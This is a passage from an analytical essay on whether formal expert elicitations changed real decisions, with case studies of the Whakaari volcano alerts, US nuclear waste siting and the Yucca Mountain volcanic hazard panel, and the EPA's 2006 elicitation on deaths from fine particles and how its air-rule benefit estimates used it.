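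The alert level is useful for this purpose because it is public and simple, and because scientists need only agree on what the volcano is doing, which is easier than agreeing on what it will do. But it does not measure the chance of an eruption. Whakaari was at level 2 on both December 2 and December 12, 2019. On the first date, the specialists' odds were below 1 percent a day. On the second, GNS Science put them at 50 to 60 percent a day in *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019) and stressed that the lower alert level did not mean a lower risk. A closure rule that used only the alert level would have treated the two days alike. This may do little harm for a walking track, because closing it early is less disruptive than evacuating a town. The elicited odds are more likely to matter when DOC decides how soon to reopen, and its published rules give no number for that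 decision.

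## Nuclear waste: elicitation in the licensing record

New Zealand's conservation managers can reopen a walking track without publishing a limit on risk, but a nuclear waste repository in the United States has to meet published limits to get a license. The Environmental Protection Agency limits how much radioactivity may escape over thousands of years, the Department of Energy has to show that its site and design will meet those limits, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether the department's case is convincing enough to grant a license. Nobody can watch a repository for 10,000 years before licensing it, so that case has to rely partly on experts' judgments. The department used formal elicitation to help choose a site, and later to estimate the chance that magma would break into the repository.

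### Ranking the sites in 1986

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the energy secretary to nominate at least five sites for the country's first repository, then recommend three of them to the president for detailed study. The study required sinking shafts to the depth of the planned repository, and the Department of Energy expected it to cost more than $500 million per site.

In December 1984 the Department of Energy published draft assessments that ranked the sites with three simple scoring methods. Many commenters objected to the methods, so the department carried out a more rigorous version of one of them, called multiattribute utility analysis (Department of Energy, 1986). In this method, analysts list the objectives, estimate how well each option meets each one, and combine the estimates using explicit trade-offs, such as how much it is worth spending to prevent a death. A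 board of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the work.

The department separated factual estimates from value judgments. Six panels of specialists estimated how a repository would perform at each site on subjects such as transport, cost and safety after closure. Four senior managers in the waste program set the trade-offs in interviews with decision analysts. Neither group knew the other's judgments until the analysts combined them, which made it hard for anyone to steer the result toward a favorite site. The panels were still not independent of the department, since an official from its headquarters led each one.

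The panel on safety after closure had to estimate the probabilities of 14 scenarios for the next 10,000 years, including movement on a fault, an eruption, drilling by people who did not know about the waste, and badly sealed shafts. Its members learned about common biases, then practiced on questions with known answers and checked their estimates. This resembles a test with seed questions, except that the results did not affect the weight given to each member's estimates. Each member then gave a best, a high and a low estimate for each scenario at each site. The panel discussed a table of these estimates, some members revised theirs, and the group agreed on final figures, often the geometric mean, which is raised less by a single very high estimate than an ordinary average is.

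The panel put the chance that nothing unusual would happen at 96 to 98 percent, depending on the site, and assigned most of the remainder to unexpected features in the rock. Members thought the most likely cause of trouble was magma at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and a large fault movement or incomplete sealing at Hanford in Washington State.

Specialists then judged how much radioactivity would escape in each scenario. Hanford had the highest estimated releases over 10,000 years, but they were only about 0.002 of the legal limit, compared with about 0.0001 for the best site. On the department's scale, where 100 means no releases and 0 means just meeting the limits, all five sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99.

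The sites differed much more in what would happen before closure than after it. The analysts converted 14 measures, including deaths, environmental damage and cost, into equivalent millions of dollars.

| Site and rock | Cost | Other impacts before closure | Total | Chosen for study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada (tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash) | 8,900 | 154 | 9,054 | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi (salt) | 9,970 | 203 | 10,173 | No |
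| Deaf Smith County, Texas (salt) | 10,620 | 193 | 10,813 | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah (salt) | 11,640 | 300 | 11,940 | No |
| Hanford, Washington (basalt, a hardened lava) | 14,350 | 142 | 14,492 | Yes |

Cost explains almost all of the differences in the totals. On a scale of 0 to 100, Yucca Mountain scored 75.7 for the period before closure and Hanford 48.5. The analysts then combined each site's two scores, with a weight k between 0 and 1:

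overall score = k × (score after closure) + (1 − k) × (score before closure)

At k = 0.5, all the specialists' conclusions about faults, eruptions and leaks could shift one site's score relative to another's by only about 0.1 points, while differences between the sites before closure shifted it by up to 13.6 points.

Someone who wants to protect future generations might choose a much higher k. In the department's trade-offs, one point on the score before closure was worth $200 million, or 50 deaths among the public. One point on the score after closure was worth roughly 13 deaths, using the Environmental Protection Agency's assumption that releases at the legal limit would cause about 700 cancer deaths in 10,000 years. At a weight of k, one death after closure therefore counts as much as about 3.8 × k/(1 − k) deaths before it. The order of the sites changed only when k reached about 0.998,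 at which one death after closure counts as much as roughly 1,900 deaths before it.

So the elicited probabilities had almost no value for ranking the sites, with one exception. Under the panel's most pessimistic figures for both scenarios and leaks, unexpected features in the rock could cause relatively large releases at Yucca Mountain, and the site dropped out of the top three if the weight k was above about 0.35. Hanford came last at every weight, under both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, as long as the analysts counted costs.

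### Why Hanford was on the list anyway

On May 28, 1986, Energy Secretary Herrington announced that the president had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, which had ranked first, third and last. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gave two main reasons for departing from the ranking.

One reason for recommending Hanford was that the siting guidelines treat cost as one of the least important considerations, and the cost estimates were still preliminary. Without the two cost measures, Hanford had the smallest preclosure impacts of any site. The other reason was that the law told the secretary to recommend sites in different kinds of rock where practicable, because sites in the same rock might share a flaw. Hanford was the only site in basalt, and Yucca Mountain was the only one in tuff.

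The argument about rock is the better one, and it settles most of the choice without any elicitation, because getting three kinds of rock means picking Yucca Mountain, Hanford and one of the salt sites. The formal ranking could then help only with the choice of salt site, and it put Richton Dome ahead of Deaf Smith by the equivalent of $640 million. The department picked Deaf Smith, which was ahead by $10 million when costs were left out. Officials added that Deaf Smith usually stayed in the top three when they tried other combinations of measures, while Richton Dome ranged from first to fourth.

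The argument about cost is harder to defend. The department's own managers had supplied the trade-offs, which already set how much money was worth spending to avoid the other harms. Hanford would have entered the top three only if those harms had counted about 72 times as much as the managers had said. If officials thought the managers had undervalued safety and the environment, they could have changed the trade-offs and published the new ones. Their partial answer was that much of the spending lay decades ahead, and that discounting it would shrink Hanford's disadvantage in particular.

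Even when the analysts set every site's costs equal, Hanford was in the top three only if k was below about 0.57. Above that, Richton Dome replaced it. By the same arithmetic as before, the choice between them depended on whether a death after closure should count for more than about five deaths before it. The analysts warned that k does not measure importance, because it depends on how wide a range each scale covers, so the "primary significance" that the department's guidelines gave to safety after closure did not necessarily call for a high k.

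Usually nobody knows what officials would have done without an elicitation, but here there is a record. *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), an article in the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange, reports that the three chosen sites were the same ones that had led the department's preliminary ranking of December 1984, before the formal analysis. By the counterfactual test, the analysis did not change the decision.

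In *A Review of the High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987) judged the analysis well done, although they had concerns about the assessed probabilities and disagreed with some of the trade-offs. But they called the logic of the recommendation "weak and unconvincing". The National Academy's board had told the department that the method was mainly useful for illuminating the factors in a decision, not for making it, and officials quoted this in their own defense.

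There is some evidence of the conceptual use the board described. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, credit the analysis with insights into each site's advantages and disadvantages. The most important was that the sites hardly differed in long-term safety but differed by billions of dollars in cost, which was not obvious from the 1984 scores. Washington State also used the analysis against the department, complaining that the department had picked the lowest-ranked site. The 1984 ranking would not have supported that objection.

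The analysts had also scored the sites one at a time, although the department had to choose a set of three. By 1987, the estimated cost of studying a site had reached $1 billion. Keeney (1987), in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize*, compared sets of three. He estimated that another set was worth the equivalent of $100 million to $400 million more than the department's, and that studying sites one after another, instead of all at once, was worth $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion more. If these figures are right, the timing of the studies, which the formal ranking did not address, mattered several times as much as the choice of sites.

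### Congress picks one site

Congress soon ended the comparison. The U.S. Code's *Selection of Yucca Mountain site* required the secretary to terminate site-specific work at every other candidate within 90 days of December 22, 1987. Yucca Mountain had ranked first, but that does not by itself show that the ranking influenced Congress's choice.

The evidence for this is thin. In the Texas Observer (1988), Carl Gertz, who managed the department's Nevada project, said Congress was unhappy with the program and wanted to get it back on track. Sam White, a lobbyist who had followed the issue for the Nuclear Waste Task Force, said members "did it because it was easy". Neither explanation involves the ranking. White said studying one site at a time might make economic sense, but he did not think it made much technical sense.

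Congress also departed from the sequential strategy Keeney had analyzed, in which a program that finds a fatal flaw at the first site moves on to the next. It closed the other sites before anyone had sunk a shaft at Yucca Mountain. After that, expert probabilities could no longer affect which site the department studied, only whether it could show that Yucca Mountain was good enough.

### Ten experts and a dike

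The department's volcanic studies became more important once Yucca Mountain was the only candidate. Small volcanoes have erupted nearby, and some of the basalt they left is about 900,000 years old. Magma usually rises through cracks as sheets called dikes. A dike that cut through the repository could damage the waste containers or carry waste to the surface.

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) reported an elicitation in which ten earth scientists estimated the yearly chance that volcanic activity would disrupt the proposed repository. Five came from universities, two from the US Geological Survey, and the other three from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Carnegie Institution and a consulting firm. Some, but not all, had worked on the Yucca Mountain project.

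The process took much more of the experts' time than the Classical Model or New Zealand's emailed questions. The Department of Energy's 2007 slides, *The Use of Expert Elicitation in Predicting the Probability of Volcanic Events*, list workshops on the data and on competing models, field trips to the nearby volcanoes, training in probability and a trial elicitation. Interviewers then questioned each expert separately. The experts saw what their answers implied, discussed the preliminary results at another workshop and could revise their answers until they signed off on a written summary.

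The organizers used the roles that the SSHAC committee recommended in 1997, a year after the volcanic study appeared. Experts had to act as evaluators, who weigh all the evidence, rather than proponents, who argue for their own theory. A facilitator was responsible for deciding how much weight each expert got. The goal was equal weights, which the committee thought defensible only under certain conditions, and the main criterion was how well each expert had acted as an evaluator. In the Classical Model, an expert who argues for their own theory can still earn a high weight by answering the seed questions well.

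This emphasis on conduct came from the two large earthquake assessments of the 1980s, whose mean hazards differed widely. A later analysis attributed the difference to how the two teams had run their studies, not to technical disagreement. The slides list the problems, including too little face-to-face discussion, too little feedback, inflexible rules for combining answers and responsibility spread among too many people. Sponsors could consider budgets and schedules, as well as how much specialists disagreed, when choosing how elaborate a study to run.

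### How a logic tree produces one probability

Each expert answered with a logic tree, a diagram that splits wherever the expert is unsure which assumption is right and gives each branch a probability. In an invented example, an expert isn't sure whether the area had four volcanic events in the past million years or eight, because some neighboring cones may have formed in a single eruption, and gives each count a 50 percent chance. The expert also thinks that either 1 event in 1,000 would send a dike through the repository (70 percent likely) or 1 in 200 would (30 percent). Multiplying the rate of events by the chance of a hit for each combination gives four possible answers.

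| Events in a million years | Chance that an event hits the repository | Weight of the branch | Hits per 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 in 200 | 15% | 2 |
| 8 | 1 in 200 | 15% | 4 |

The weighted mean is about 1.3 hits per 100 million years, although the branches that hold 70 percent of the weight give less than one.

The real trees had many more branches. Experts had to decide how far back to count eruptions, whether the volcanic field was waxing or waning, where to draw the boundaries of volcanic zones and how long a dike could be. In one of Alexander McBirney's models, the count went back five million years and each past eruption raised the estimated chance of another nearby, with a smoothing distance of 9 kilometers. One of William Hackett's models went back one million years and used 3.2 kilometers. A longer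 distance spreads the estimated danger farther from the old volcanoes, so two good scientists using the same map could give quite different odds for the same patch of ground.

Whether such differences matter depends on the cutoff below which planners can leave an event out of the safety case. In the 1986 ranking, the experts set aside any scenario whose highest probability was under 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million a year. At that cutoff, the invented expert's mean of 1.3 in 100 million would keep volcanoes in the safety case, while the median, which is below 1 in 100 million, would exclude them.

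Pooling can have the same effect, since one very high answer among ten can lift the equal-weighted mean above the cutoff. The facilitator's choice of weights can therefore matter as much as any geological evidence, which helps explain why the organizers worried about outliers and advocates.

Volcanoes remained a subject of the licensing work. The panel's frequencies were meant to go directly into the performance assessment, the model that predicts how much radioactivity escapes and how people might be exposed to it. Without a panel, the department's own volcanologists would have supplied an estimate. That estimate would have changed what the department had to do only if it had fallen clearly below the cutoff. Even then, the commission might not have accepted it, because its staff had already objected to how the department used its own experts.

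### What the regulator was afraid of

The staff set out its position in the same year as the volcanic study, in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996). It accepted that technical work relies on expert judgment throughout and that the department would need it. It recommended considering formal elicitation when data were not reasonably obtainable, when uncertainties were large and mattered to compliance, when more than one model fitted the data, or when someone had to judge whether a simplifying assumption was cautious enough.

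But Kotra and colleagues worried about the influence elicitation might have. Since 1989 the commission's staff had complained that the department's plans relied too heavily on elicited opinion as a substitute for measurements. They had also criticized how the department ran two of its elicitations and how it used the results to decide what to investigate at the site. Budget cuts had since led the department to plan on collecting fewer data. Kotra and colleagues most feared that elicitation would change decisions by persuading an agency not to collect data it needed, for example by not drilling a hole.

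The National Academy of Sciences and the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which Kotra and colleagues cite, had also raised concerns about bias and conflicts of interest at the department. Critics said that the department relied almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors. The mixed membership of the volcanic panel looks like a response to this criticism, and the panel might have been different without the pressure.

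The regulator's attitude mattered again after 1996, when magnetic surveys suggested that more volcanoes might lie buried under Crater Flat, the basin beside Yucca Mountain, than the panel had known about. The department tested how adding more buried volcanoes to the count would change the panel's result. The mean frequency rose modestly, and the department sent this finding to the commission in 2002.

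The commission's staff replied that the submission was not an adequate basis for judging how much the new data mattered. In 2003 the department committed to more fieldwork and an update of the whole elicitation. A helicopter flew a low-altitude magnetic survey, and crews drilled into seven of the anomalies. They found four different basalts, between about 11 million and 3.8 million years old, while some other anomalies turned out to be blocks of faulted tuff. An expert who counted eruptions over the past five million years might have had reason to change the count, but one who counted only the past million years would not.

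This is the clearest change of action in the Yucca Mountain record, but the elicitation was only partly responsible for it. New data raised the doubt, and the regulator's objection forced the work. The regulator's staff would probably have asked about buried volcanoes even if the department had never convened a panel. The 1996 study added a number that depended explicitly on the count of past volcanoes, so both sides could see that the count mattered and argue about how much. It also set the standard for an acceptable answer, because once ten named experts had judged the old evidence through workshops and field trips, the department could not easily replace their judgment with a quick recalculation by its own staff.

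### What a license needs from an elicitation

A new estimate of volcanic frequency affects a license application differently depending on whether it crosses the cutoff or only changes the size of a risk already in the calculation. Suppose the legal limit on expected dose is 100 units and a repository's estimated dose is 15, of which volcanoes contribute 10, in proportion to the frequency of dikes. If a new panel's estimate of that frequency is twice the old one, the total rises to 25 and the repository still passes. The estimate would have to be more than 9.5 times the old one for the repository to fail.

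If the first panel had put the frequency just below the cutoff, the volcanic contribution would have disappeared from the total, along with most of the reason to model eruptions, survey for buried basalt or drill. A small difference between two panels could therefore decide years of work without affecting whether the repository gets its license. Someone who looked only at the final decision would conclude that the panel had been useless, while someone who looked only at the work plan would probably exaggerate how much safer it had made the public.

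Regulators have a reason to want elicitations even when they don't change the decision. A commission ruling on what will happen in 10,000 years cannot check the prediction, so it has to check the reasoning. Kotra and colleagues wrote that their ability to evaluate an application would depend largely on how transparently the Department of Energy collected and interpreted its data. Scientists who don't hold a formal elicitation still use their judgment when they choose an equation or throw out a measurement, but nobody writes it down. In the volcanic study, a critic could find the branch where a named expert chose a smoothing distance and work out how a different choice would change the result.

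This is a good defense of elicitation, although it justifies keeping the record more than relying on the number. The siting decision also shows a limit of this defense. In 1986 the department published an unusually open analysis and then departed from it. Openness did not stop officials from choosing Hanford, but it let Gregory and Lichtenstein, Washington State and anyone else see which trade-offs the choice implied. Outsiders could not make that kind of criticism on Montserrat, where the authorities never explained to the scientists why they moved a boundary.

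A transparent record can also protect an applicant that should be collecting more data. A report by ten respected experts with hundreds of pages of documentation is harder to challenge than an engineer's guess, even if both rely on data from the same few volcanoes. The commission's staff avoided this problem in 2002 by treating the panel's result as one piece of evidence that new measurements could overturn.

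The estimate of volcanic frequency never affected a final decision. The department applied for a license on June 3, 2008, with the update to the volcanic study due to be finished during the commission's review. On March 3, 2010, the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application, and Congress agreed to end the project's funding after that fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal* describes how the administration instead looked for a site whose neighbors would consent to it. In 2017 the law still named Yucca Mountain as the only candidate. A lower estimate of the chance of an eruption would probably not have saved the project, because the opposition within the government did not depend on that estimate.

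## Fine particles: the US Environmental Protection Agency's elicitation and its rules

In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had twelve scientists estimate how many deaths a cut in fine particles would prevent. Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 microns across and come from vehicles, power plants, fires and other sources. The EPA included the results in the analyses behind dozens of air rules, so there are many more finished decisions to examine than for Yucca Mountain, where the government abandoned the license application that used the panel's estimate.

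Federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of any rule that will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. For an air rule, EPA models how much cleaner the air will become. It then estimates how many deaths the rule will prevent, using a concentration-response function, which relates pollution levels to the death rate. It multiplies that number by the value of a statistical life, which, like the value of a life that Marzocchi and Woo estimated for Vesuvius, comes from the price of a small cut in the risk of dying.

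Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the monetary value of the benefits in EPA's air rules, so the benefit estimates depended mostly on the concentration-response function, which relates particle levels to death rates. The agency took this function from published research, mainly a study of about 500,000 adults by the American Cancer Society and a smaller one of about 8,000 adults in six cities. It expressed uncertainty about the function only through a study's standard error, which covers sampling error but not the possibility that something other than particles caused the extra deaths in dirtier cities, or that low concentrations do no harm.

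Some researchers and industry groups complained that this made the benefits look more certain than they were. In 2000 the Senate Appropriations Committee directed EPA to have the National Academies review its methods. In the resulting 2002 report, the National Research Council supported the general approach but made 34 recommendations. One was to develop probability distributions for the main uncertainties, using formal elicitation where data were limited or conflicting.

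### Five experts, then twelve

EPA began with a pilot, which Industrial Economics' *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2004) describes. The consultancy recruited five experts through peer nomination from two National Research Council committees on particles and interviewed each for six to eight hours. It mainly asked them how much the yearly death rate would change if the annual average concentration changed by 1 microgram per cubic meter.

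The experts' median answers ranged from about zero to 0.7 percent. Every expert gave at least a 5 percent chance that particles did not cause the deaths. When the consultants pooled the five distributions with equal weights, the variance was nearly three times that of the main studies combined. They advised against using this pooled distribution directly in policy analyses. They recommended a larger panel, a workshop before the interviews, and research into test questions that could show whose judgments deserved more confidence. The experts had taken a short practice quiz scored with Cooke's method, but their scores did not affect their weights.

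The full study followed most of this advice but did not weight experts by performance. According to Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006), a two-part nomination process produced eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one physician. They met in January 2006, gave interviews of about eight hours each, and met again in June to discuss everyone's anonymous answers. Each expert gave a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile for the fall in adult deaths that would follow a 1-microgram cut, and saw their answers graphed as they adjusted them. Four experts made changes after the June meeting, but only one changed any percentiles.

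Ten of the twelve experts put the chance that particles cause early death at 90 percent or more, and the other two put it at 70 and 35 percent. Only one included a threshold, a level below which particles do no harm, in the function. The experts' median estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 percent, and the lowest was about the same as the highest in the pilot. Industrial Economics attributes the rise from the pilot mainly to new research, but acknowledges that the choice of panel may have contributed.

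In a region where 100,000 adults die each year, cutting fine particles by 1 microgram per cubic meter would prevent 700 deaths a year by the lowest of the experts' median estimates and 1,600 by the highest. At $9 million per life, the difference is about $8 billion a year.

The panel included Douglas Dockery and Arden Pope, who led the two studies that EPA already used, and the experts relied mostly on the two groups of people those studies followed. The elicitation was therefore largely a reassessment of evidence the agency would have used anyway. Its main contribution was a wider range of uncertainty, since in almost every case an expert's distribution was wider than the statistical error reported in the most influential studies.

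### What the reviewers questioned

*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarizes the comments of six specialists who reviewed the full study. All six thought the study was of high quality, and one of them, Granger Morgan, urged others across the agency to copy it. They had doubts about who was on the panel, how the panel had handled causation, and how officials might use the results.

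Warner North wanted at least one well-known skeptic on the panel. Douglas Crawford-Brown made a similar point and warned that searching the published literature for candidates could miss people whose work had not appeared in journals. Industrial Economics had found that removing any one expert would change the pooled result by no more than 8 percent, so one more skeptic would not have changed the average much. But EPA later summarized the panel as a range from the lowest expert's estimate to the highest, and a single person can move either end of that range.

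The reviewers also worried that experts had expressed their doubts about causation in two ways. Suppose two experts think there is a 70 percent chance that particles kill, and that if they do, a 1-microgram cut reduces deaths by 1 percent. One expert answers "1 percent, if the link is causal" and gives the 70 percent separately. The other answers 0.7 percent, having already allowed for the doubt. An analyst has to multiply the first answer by 0.7 and leave the second unchanged. David Stieb thought the mixture made the distributions ambiguous, and Morgan was unsure whether the experts who combined the two judgments had understood what they were doing.

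North also wanted more research and discussion before officials used such estimates widely in decisions. EPA had already ruled out using them for the most important of those decisions.

### What EPA would not use the answers for

In the pilot's October 2003 interview protocol, reproduced in EPA's *Briefing Book Contents*, the agency told the experts it would not consider their answers in deciding the air quality standard then under review, but might use them in that standard's impact analysis. In its cover note to the full study, EPA similarly limited the study's purpose to describing uncertainty in the benefits.

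The law explains part of this. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must set the national standard at a level that protects health "with an adequate margin of safety" and may not consider costs, so a dollar figure for benefits could not affect the standard. But the agency must consider evidence about health, which includes estimates of how deadly the particles are, so keeping the elicitation out was at least partly its own choice. EPA had a separate process for reviewing the science behind the standard.

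The full study would have been hard to use anyway because it was finished so late. A court had ordered EPA to issue the standard by September 2006, and the agency issued it on September 21, the same date as the study's final report. Mansfield and Patil's summary of the peer reviews is dated eight days later. The interviews ended in April, so officials could have seen the experts' answers earlier, but they would have been relying on work that reviewers had not finished checking.

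### From an appendix to the summary table

The pilot results first appeared in the draft impact analysis of January 2006. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Particulate Matter* (2006) that EPA put them in an appendix, although the National Academies had wanted such results in the main analysis. EPA left all the draft's benefit estimates out of the executive summary because it considered them too uncertain.

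The final analysis (EPA 2006), published in October, gave the twelve experts much more prominence. Its summary table showed the lowest and highest expert estimates next to the usual estimate from the American Cancer Society study. The agency had tightened the daily limit to 35 micrograms per cubic meter and kept the annual limit at 15. The table also covered a stricter option with an annual limit of 14. The adopted standard would cost $5.4 billion in 2020 and the stricter one $7.9 billion.

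| Basis for the estimate of deaths | Benefits of adopted standard ($bn) | Net benefits of adopted standard ($bn) | Benefits of stricter option ($bn) | Net benefits of stricter option ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Cancer Society study | 17 | 12 | 30 | 22 |
| Lowest expert | 9 | 3.5 | 17 | 8.7 |
| Highest expert | 76 | 70 | 140 | 130 |

The stricter option has higher net benefits in every row, whether the estimate comes from the usual study, the most doubtful expert or the most worried one. Its extra cost of $2.5 billion would have exceeded its extra benefit only if that benefit were less than a third of what the most doubtful expert's figures implied. So the elicitation could not have changed a choice based only on net benefits, and the law did not allow EPA to choose on that basis.

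The panel's membership mattered more to whether the adopted standard's benefits exceeded its costs. If a thirteenth expert had been certain that particles do not kill, that expert's estimate would have included only the benefits other than avoided deaths. These are 5 to 15 percent of $17 billion, or $0.9 billion to $2.6 billion, which is less than the cost. The bottom of EPA's published range would then have been a net loss. The panel's average would hardly have changed, so an official relying on it would have had no reason to change the decision.

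Later analyses presented benefits the same way. EPA's *Control of Emissions from Marine SI and Small SI Engines* (2008), which covers engines such as those in boats and lawnmowers, estimated benefits for 2030 of $1.8 billion to $4.4 billion using the American Cancer Society study for particle deaths, and $1.1 billion to $12 billion using the experts' judgments. One expert's estimate fell below the range set by the two main studies, five fell inside it and six fell above. Industry groups had wanted EPA to acknowledge more uncertainty, but when it did, the range widened mostly toward larger benefits. By the agency's figures, benefits would be at least eight times costs, so the wider range gave no reason to drop the rule.

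EPA also used the experts' functions in its range of $3.6 billion to $16 billion a year for tightening the ozone standard, because measures that reduce ozone also reduce fine particles. In a review of another proposed rule, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, quotes the agency as offering the twelve expert estimates "in addition to our core estimates", which by then came from published studies.

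The elicitation was still among the sources for the main analysis in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Proposed Revisions* (2012), which concerned the next revision of the particle standard. It is less clear when the agency stopped featuring it. According to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a 2026 critique from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, the results went into dozens of analyses in the 2000s and 2010s, and EPA's more recent ranges came from two epidemiological studies. The agency likely moved away from the elicitation partly because it was dated. Researchers had published longer follow-ups of both groups of people, and EPA's scientific assessment concluded in 2009 that the link was causal, which removed one of the main uncertainties the experts had been asked to judge.

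The panel may have had some conceptual influence. In 2010 EPA stopped using a threshold of 10 micrograms in its benefit estimates, so it also counted deaths prevented in air below that level. Resources for the Future reports that the agency summarized expert opinion on thresholds that year, and that nearly all of it favored no threshold. Eleven of the twelve panelists had not included one. But EPA had already assumed no threshold in its January 2006 draft, before interviewing most of the panel, and its scientific advisers also supported that assumption.

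### Nine rules recalculated

Economists later applied the experts' pooled judgments to nine air rules that EPA issued between 2011 and 2013. Together the rules cost about $18 billion a year, and the agency estimated that they would save 20,000 to 55,000 lives a year. The economists tested whether the cost per life saved was below the value of a statistical life, then $9 million to $10 million.

With the American Cancer Society estimate, seven rules passed and two failed. The two that failed covered small boilers, such as those that heat schools and shops, and certain stationary engines. The average of the experts' judgments made every rule look somewhat better value, but the same two still failed.

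The most expensive of the nine rules, the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards for power plants, cost about $11 billion a year. EPA's lower estimate was that the standards would save 3,800 lives, worth about $34 billion at $9 million each. In the 2006 analysis, the lowest expert estimate of deaths avoided was about half the usual one. Halving the estimate for the mercury rule would still leave benefits of about $17 billion. It would have to fall by about two-thirds before the lives saved were worth less than the cost.

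The result depends on using the average. The 90 percent range from the pooled judgments ran from a cost per life saved low enough to justify all nine rules to no lives saved at all. Even if they saved no lives, two rules, one on pollution that crosses state lines and one on oil refineries, would be worth their cost because of energy savings or benefits such as less bronchitis and clearer views. An official who required near certainty that lives would be saved could have rejected most of the others, but could also have done so before the elicitation by pointing out that the studies might not have proved causation.

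Performance weights might have given a different answer, but nobody can calculate them for this panel because it had no seed questions. A separate European elicitation asked six experts on the health effects of fine particles 12 seed questions. Those who gave more informative answers tended to estimate smaller effects on mortality, and weighting by performance narrowed the combined range. With equal weights, however, the six experts' results were close to those of EPA's twelve.

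Even a larger difference might not have changed how strict the rules were. The Clean Air Act generally requires major sources of hazardous pollutants to meet limits that the best available controls can achieve, so a higher estimate of deaths would not automatically produce a tighter limit. Resources for the Future acknowledges that the law often does not let EPA base its decisions on estimated costs and benefits, but calls these estimates a critical part of the public justification. To that extent, the experts' numbers had at most a symbolic use.

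### EPA stops pricing the deaths

In January 2026 EPA issued a rule on nitrogen oxides from new combustion turbines, which burn gas to generate power. EPA (2026) said in the accompanying economic analysis that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". It said it would continue to estimate emissions until it was confident enough in its modeling to put a monetary value on their effects.

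The agency gave uncertainty as its reason, writing that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that pollution had fallen and the effects of further cuts were harder to determine. It objected to single estimates and to multiplying each ton of emissions by a national average benefit, which ignores how many people live downwind. It also questioned whether to count benefits in places that already met the national standard. It listed some methods it had used or considered for describing uncertainty, such as alternative concentration-response assumptions, but did not mention the elicitation.

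EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, defended the change on social media, saying that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set limits. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reported his defense and noted that the turbine rule included no analysis of health benefits. An EPA press secretary also told reporters that the agency was still considering health benefits (Michigan Public, 2026). Emissions figures alone can't support such a claim. It also requires working out how emissions change people's exposure and how exposure changes their health, as the Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution* explains.

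Some of EPA's criticisms are fair. A national average per ton is a crude measure, and the 2006 panel could not improve it, because the experts judged only the effects of breathing the particles. The agency had also publicized its estimates without much caution. In its press release for the 2024 particle standard, it promised "up to $46 billion" in net benefits, with no lower figure alongside it.

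However, EPA's 2006 analysis put the experts' range in its summary table, so the complaint that the agency gave single estimates instead of ranges describes that analysis poorly. Resources for the Future adds that the agency's software has long produced ranges and that several scientific review panels have endorsed its treatment of uncertainty. The institute's economists have worked on such methods for decades, so they are defending their own field. The institute also argues that EPA accepts uncertainty in estimating costs. In the turbine analysis, EPA did not know how many companies would build a newly favored type of turbine, so it assumed two to four every five years and reported net savings of $34 million to $87 million over eight years.

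EPA has not said that the missing benefits are zero, but officials could easily make the mistake of treating them as zero when they see a dollar figure for costs and no figure for deaths. Zero is lower than the estimate any of the twelve experts gave, including the one who thought there was only a 35 percent chance that particles kill.

The experts also considered low concentrations, which EPA now treats as a special source of doubt. They gave separate answers for air at 18 and at 7 micrograms per cubic meter; the annual standard that EPA adopted in 2024 is 9. At 7 micrograms, one expert cut the probability of a causal link from 99 to 75 percent, but nine of the twelve still put it at 90 percent or more. EPA (2012) similarly told Congress in a letter that studies had found deaths associated with particles well below the standard at the time and had not observed a safe level.

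The change of policy is easier to explain by who was running the agency than by what the experts said. UARG (2018), a group of electric utilities, told EPA that it had often relied improperly on "co-benefits", meaning gains from reducing pollutants that a rule did not target and that other parts of the law already covered. Economists usually reply that a life saved counts the same whichever pollutant the rule targets. In 2019, during the first Trump administration, the agency left particle benefits out of a proposal to revise the mercury rule. It resumed counting them under Biden. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* says the fossil fuel industry had sought to exclude these benefits for years.

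The omission may have made little difference to the turbine rule. EPA expected the rule to reduce emissions in 2032 by 15 to 296 tons compared with existing requirements and practice, so the health benefits measured this way would probably have been small. A comparison with the stricter rule that the agency proposed in 2024 would have been more informative, because the value of the deaths that the stricter version would have prevented could have counted against weakening the rule. The Clean Air Task Force's *EPA's final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026) calls the final version far weaker.

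EPA says it will investigate how to treat benefits below the national standard and will have other scientists review any new method. A new expert panel could help with that question, since the last panel gave its answers twenty years ago and much of the evidence on cleaner air is more recent. But the panel's estimates could affect the balance of costs and benefits only if the agency started calculating that balance again.

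## Medicines, food and COVID-19: counts and case reports

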